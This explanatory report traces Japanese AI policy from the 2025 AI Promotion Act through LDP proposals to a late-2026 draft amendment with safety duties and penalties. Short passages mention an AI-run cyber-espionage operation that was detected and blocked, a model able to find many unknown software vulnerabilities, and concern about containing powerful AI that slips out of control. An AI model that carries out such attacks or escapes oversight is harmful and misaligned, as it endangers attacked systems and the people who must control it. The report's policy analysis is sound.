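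These figures explain why the government wanted a law to promote AI, but they are weaker evidence against regulation. Japan had fallen behind without any AI law, so strict rules cannot have been the cause. Survey results in the same summary could support regulation. Only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, and 77% thought AI needed regulation. Officials believed that anxiety was keeping people from using AI. If they were right, enforceable duties for the largest developers might have encouraged people to use it. But the Cabinet Office also cited a newspaper poll in which about 80% of people who had used AI felt more hope than worry, while about 70% of non-users felt more worry than hope. Using AI may reassure people more than regulation would, although hopeful people are also more likely to try it.

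Business had good access to the process. Five of the study group's 14 members came from companies or industry bodies, including a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, and the vice-chair of a software industry association. One member came from a consumer organisation. Nine of the 15 hearings were with companies. Businesses generally prefer guidelines to penalties, and they would readily support the concern about over-cautious Japanese firms. But officials had favoured soft law for years, so it is hard to know how much persuading they needed.

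Existing law is a more convincing explanation. Japan could already punish fraud, defamation and computer crime, and ministries were regulating AI in cars and medical devices. A government that sees AI risks mainly in these terms will see little need for a new regulator. The weakness of this approach is that criminal laws mostly punish the person who misuses a model, and do not generally require the developer to test it or protect its weights. The draft Basic Act was meant to impose those requirements.

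The change of American administration came too late to explain the decision. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, two months after Japanese officials had written the November outline. The experts' December draft still described Biden's order as being in force, and its recommendation to limit binding rules had not changed since February 2024. Trump's election on 5 November may have encouraged officials, and the revocation made it easier to defend a bill without penalties. Habuka, writing for CSIS in February 2025 after the interim report appeared, described the Japanese policy as a light touch.

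Events in Tokyo fit the timing better. Shigeru Ishiba succeeded Kishida as prime minister on 1 October 2024. Three days later, he told parliament that he would make it easier to develop and deploy AI in Japan and strengthen central control of AI policy, which closely matched the eventual bill. The governing coalition then lost its lower house majority on 27 October. It now needed opposition votes, and a bill to promote AI was easier to pass than one that raised disputes about thresholds, trade secrets and fines. Taira, who had chaired the project team, was by then digital minister in Ishiba's cabinet, but the bill still omitted the duties.

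Most likely, officials who already preferred soft law found a way to give the party its basic law without a fight over regulation. They could credibly cite existing laws to justify this approach, and the election gave them a practical reason to take it.

### The case for binding rules, and the replies

The best argument for binding rules is that a voluntary system is weakest after a serious incident, when the government most needs it. A developer has little to lose by answering routine questions, but one that may face lawsuits has good reason to keep quiet. The experts replied that a stated duty has some force even without penalties. This is plausible for Japanese companies, which have to deal with the same ministries year after year, but less so for foreign developers, the main target of the draft Basic Act.

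Several of the experts' other objections also apply more to regulation in general than to the draft. They worried about the burden on start-ups, which Atsumi & Sakai had understood the draft to exclude. They also worried that statutes would go out of date, but the drafters wanted industry to write and revise the detailed standards. Their better objections were that nobody could reliably identify dangerous models and that Japan would struggle to enforce its rules abroad. These problems would have justified a narrower law, perhaps only a duty to answer questions after an incident, with a fine large enough for a global company to notice, but the Act does not go even that far.

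Supporters of the Act can reply that the government may add such a duty later. In its January explanation of the review clause, the Cabinet Office wrote that the government would consider legislation if new risks appeared or if it expected them to. Waiting is reasonable for problems such as fraud, where there are many cases and each is limited in scale. It is much worse for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the first clear case could be a catastrophe. The government would have to act on earlier signs of danger, and much of that evidence is in developers' own test results, which the Act gives it no power to obtain.

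## What has the party asked for since the Act was passed?

In May 2026, a year after parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, the LDP asked the government to examine penalties for companies that refuse official requests for information. The party also wanted lawmakers to stop waiting for serious harm before starting work on new rules. In November 2026, the government outlined an amendment to the Act that went further than the party had asked by including safety duties for companies that provide powerful AI.

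### Who took over from the project team

Taira became digital minister in October 2024, and ministers by custom give up their party posts. His agency opened GENAI to its own staff in May 2025. On 20 May, his former colleagues at the party's digital headquarters brought him the "Digital Nippon 2025" proposal, which covered data strategy, training and the use of AI, according to the Digital Agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025). In October 2025, OpenAI's video app Sora 2 was producing clips that closely resembled Japanese anime. Taira said he hoped the company would deal with this voluntarily, and raised the possibility of using the new Act if it did not. He left the cabinet later that month, when Sanae Takaichi became prime minister.

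By then the party had an AI and web3 Subcommittee, which combined the subjects of the two teams Taira had chaired. Taira was deputy chair of a different team, under Seiji Kihara, according to *Policy Recommendations from Project Team on Next-Generation AI and On-Chain Finance Vision* on Masaaki Taira's website. That team's recommendations were mostly about payments and digital assets. The annexes to the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) name the subcommittee's guests and outside experts, but none of the politicians who ran it.

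There was more continuity among the experts. Okada, Tonomura and Ikegai, three of the five people who wrote the draft Basic Act, were in the subcommittee's working group. Okada and Ikegai also sat on the government's panel of AI experts, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes for April 2026.

The subcommittee wrote in 2026 that the ideas in "three editions" of the white papers had become policy, but only the 2023 and 2024 editions are easy to identify. The third may be the AI part of Digital Nippon 2025, or the subcommittee may have counted its 2026 paper. The subcommittee went back to the 2024 paper for its proposals on law, so a 2025 edition, if there was one, probably added little on that subject.

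### December 2025: double the staff of the AISI

On 19 December 2025 the subcommittee issued an urgent proposal on the AISI, about three weeks after hearing from the institute's director, Akiko Murakami. The party wanted the world's AI developers to commission the institute to evaluate their frontier models before announcing or releasing them. Under the proposal, the AISI would at first work with other public and private bodies, and later build its own capacity for technical evaluation. It would also get better at assessing AI's use in cyberattacks and in defence against them.

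The AISI had about 30 people. The party asked the government to use that year's supplementary budget to start expanding it towards 60, with its British counterpart as the benchmark. Under the party's proposal, every ministry would lend the institute staff, and ministries with a large role in digital policy would lend several people. The institute could pay experts more than civil servants earn. The party also asked that the Cabinet Office supervise the institute jointly with its existing ministries, and that the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry give it stable grants.

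Higher pay is probably the most important of these requests, because the AISI competes with the developers it evaluates for the same small pool of people. A well-staffed institute would still have depended on developers' goodwill, since no Japanese law required them to submit a model for testing. Some were willing to cooperate, and at a government meeting in autumn 2025 a speaker welcomed a company's cooperation agreement with the AISI and called for faster work on strengthening the institute, according to the Cabinet Office.

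Progress on staff and money is harder to establish. In May 2026 the party was still asking for more staff, flexible salaries and secure funding, which suggests it thought the work was unfinished. In its 2026 revision of the AI Basic Plan, the government promised to strengthen the institute "fundamentally" and hire more technical experts, but gave no target for staff or budget.

### AI White Paper 2.0 and the case for acting earlier

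The subcommittee published its white paper on 19 May 2026 as part of a wider package, Digital Nippon 2026. MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026) described the paper's approach as a flexible mix of soft and hard law. Most of the paper is about using AI throughout the economy, and the legal proposals are in the last chapter.

The party's main request concerns Article 16, under which the government investigates harmful uses of AI and gives guidance. The Liberal Democratic Party asked the Cabinet Office to examine "more effective and appropriate measures, including penalties" against bad-faith operators that ignore requests under the article. It argued that in an emergency Japan must not have less information than the United States, Europe and China, whose authorities have broad legal powers. This is the drafters' Scenario B from 2024,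 in which a foreign developer answers other regulators first. The subcommittee based its case on what might happen in a crisis and did not cite a company that had refused a Japanese request.

The party also asked the Cabinet Office to keep examining whether operators of AI that is especially important as social infrastructure should report on how they keep it safe. The reporting duty in the 2024 draft applied instead to developers that the state designated based on the scale and purpose of their models. A test based on importance to society would cover a modest model that many hospitals rely on, but it could miss a much more dangerous one with few users in Japan.

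More broadly, the subcommittee argued that AI was changing too fast for Japan's usual approach to lawmaking. Japanese lawmakers normally begin work on a law once they can point to "legislative facts", meaning evidence of a problem that existing law cannot handle. In practice, the subcommittee wrote, this means waiting until a serious accident or harm has occurred. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, could malfunction in ways that affect people's lives, bodies and property, and even national security. Japanese industry also planned to build specialised products and robots on general models, and would inherit any safety problems in those models.

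The party's most concrete evidence came from cybersecurity. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic announced that it had detected and blocked what it called the first large-scale cyber-espionage operation that AI carried out mostly by itself. In April 2026 it emerged that the company's Mythos model could find large numbers of unknown vulnerabilities in major software without human help. Anthropic withheld the model from general release for security reasons.

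Both examples support the claim that serious risks can appear before a disaster. Japan knew about them only because Anthropic had disclosed them, which strengthens the case for a reporting duty. However, the party asked only for continued study of such a duty.

The government's experts objected in 2025 that lawmakers need time to define what is forbidden. That objection is weaker against a reporting requirement, which would place little burden on a large developer and would help the government learn whether stricter rules are needed.

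The subcommittee asked officials to start checking government and infrastructure systems for vulnerabilities at once, rather than wait for new laws on cyberattacks. It also asked them to test whether essential services could keep running during an AI-driven attack, and asked the financial regulator to work with industry on early warnings and joint exercises.

### Chips, copyright and a summit

The white paper's first theme is "AI sovereignty". The subcommittee wanted Japan to have enough control over the whole chain of chips, electricity, data and models to keep essential services running if a foreign supplier cut the country off. It thought that funding domestic general-purpose models, as many governments had been doing, was too narrow a goal. Under its approach, Japan would secure autonomy in areas such as defence and public administration and use the best foreign technology elsewhere.

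The party also wants Japan to make itself hard to replace. The Japanese original, 自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), gives Japan's share of the world market as 28% for chipmaking equipment and 78% for photoresist, a light-sensitive material used to print circuits. It cites a fiscal 2026 budget of ¥387.3 billion to develop a foundation model for robots and other machines. Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*, citing Kyodo News, reported in April that the party would propose ¥1 trillion for AI in scientific research and the training of more than 3,000 experts.

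On copyright, the subcommittee wanted the government to use the Act against services that often produce infringing material. The Cabinet Office would ask the companies running them what they were doing to prevent it and what data they had trained their models on, and would then issue guidance. In February 2026 the party had questioned TikTok's Japanese arm about Seedance 2.0, a video model from TikTok's parent company. The party wrote that earlier requests had led foreign companies to make some improvements. The proposal would give creators more help than the 2024 paper did. It would do this by pressing companies about their models' output, and would not generally require them to seek permission for training.

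The party asked the communications ministry to lead talks, building on the Hiroshima AI Process, about when to audit particularly powerful future models that could threaten society, and how to contain a threat if one arose. This request is closer to the problem of losing control of AI than anything in the two earlier white papers. The party gave no technical detail on containment, and officials would have needed American cooperation to audit most of the models. The party also wanted Japan to host the AI summit in fiscal 2028.

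Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke to the subcommittee on 29 October 2025 about the company's approach to responsible AI and its commercial plans in Japan. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, spoke on 17 March 2026 about the arrival of artificial general intelligence and said the changes so far were "only the beginning of an enormous transformation". Most of the 26 meetings listed in the annex, however, were about industry, finance or public services.

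### How much the government put in its plan

The cabinet adopted Japan's first AI Basic Plan under the Act on 23 December 2025, four days after the party's proposal on the AISI. The Cabinet Office's summary of the draft plan lists guidelines, investigations, advice and a stronger AISI as the domestic tools for governing AI. Officials began revising the plan within months. The Cabinet Office's draft revision, published in mid-2026, included much of what the party wanted, but less on enforcement.

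| Party's request, May 2026 | Government's draft revision, 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Examine penalties for ignoring Article 16 requests | Use Article 16 more flexibly and keep reviewing the Act, with no commitment on penalties |
| Keep examining safety reports by operators of especially important AI | No reporting duty |
| Pursue "AI sovereignty" through partnerships and Japan's strengths in chips | The same goal, under the same name |
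| Lead talks on auditing and containing very powerful models | Lead international talks on governing high-performance AI |
| Host an AI summit in fiscal 2028 | Host one early, with no date |
| Expand public advice desks for people harmed by AI | The same, in very similar words |

Officials described the AISI's future work as model evaluation, traceability, guardrails and information-sharing in a crisis, the same list in the same order that the party had used. The match is too close to be a coincidence, but the party and officials could have influenced each other, since the Cabinet Office had briefed the party on drafts of the first plan in October and December 2025.

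The party had also asked for a commission to review laws across all ministries on the assumption that AI agents would be acting for people. A government panel with a similar purpose met for the first time on 24 November 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The panel's two subjects were how far AI could do work reserved for licensed professionals and who was responsible for contracts that AI agents made. It planned to settle its basic approach by the end of the year.

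### From Article 16 to a draft amendment

The Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office. Before it passed, Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible, told parliament that officials would use Article 16 where existing law could not easily deal with a threat to people's rights. In May 2026 the party wrote that research under the article was under way, but gave no example of a formal investigation that had changed a company's behaviour. It said foreign firms had improved their services because of requests from the government and the party, and did not mention Article 16 there.

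The government moved towards binding rules on 11 November 2026, when a Cabinet Office working group presented a first draft, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). Companies whose AI exceeded a certain level of performance would have to take safety measures and report to the state. The government could issue recommendations, and then orders backed by penalties.

A week later the group narrowed its proposal to providers of high-performance AI that criminals could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would cover foreign companies and penalize only providers that failed to report or disobeyed an order, 日本時事新聞 reported. A company with weak safeguards would therefore have a chance to fix them before being punished.

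The government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill on 27 November (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties*, 2026). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum fine at ¥100 million, about $628,000, and the maximum prison term for individuals at one year. Officials could inspect companies with inadequate safety measures. The fine is a hundred times the maximum under the digital platform act but still tiny for the largest developers, whose managers in Japan may worry more about prison.

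The party's May request had been about companies that withhold information, but the government was now also proposing a duty to make powerful AI safe. The Chinese technology site IT之家, citing Kyodo News, reported that the amendment would require companies to report serious incidents and was meant to address threats including AI that slips out of control. The government's experts had proposed no new rule for that risk in February 2025. At the start of December 2026 the amendment was still an outline, and parliament had not voted on it.
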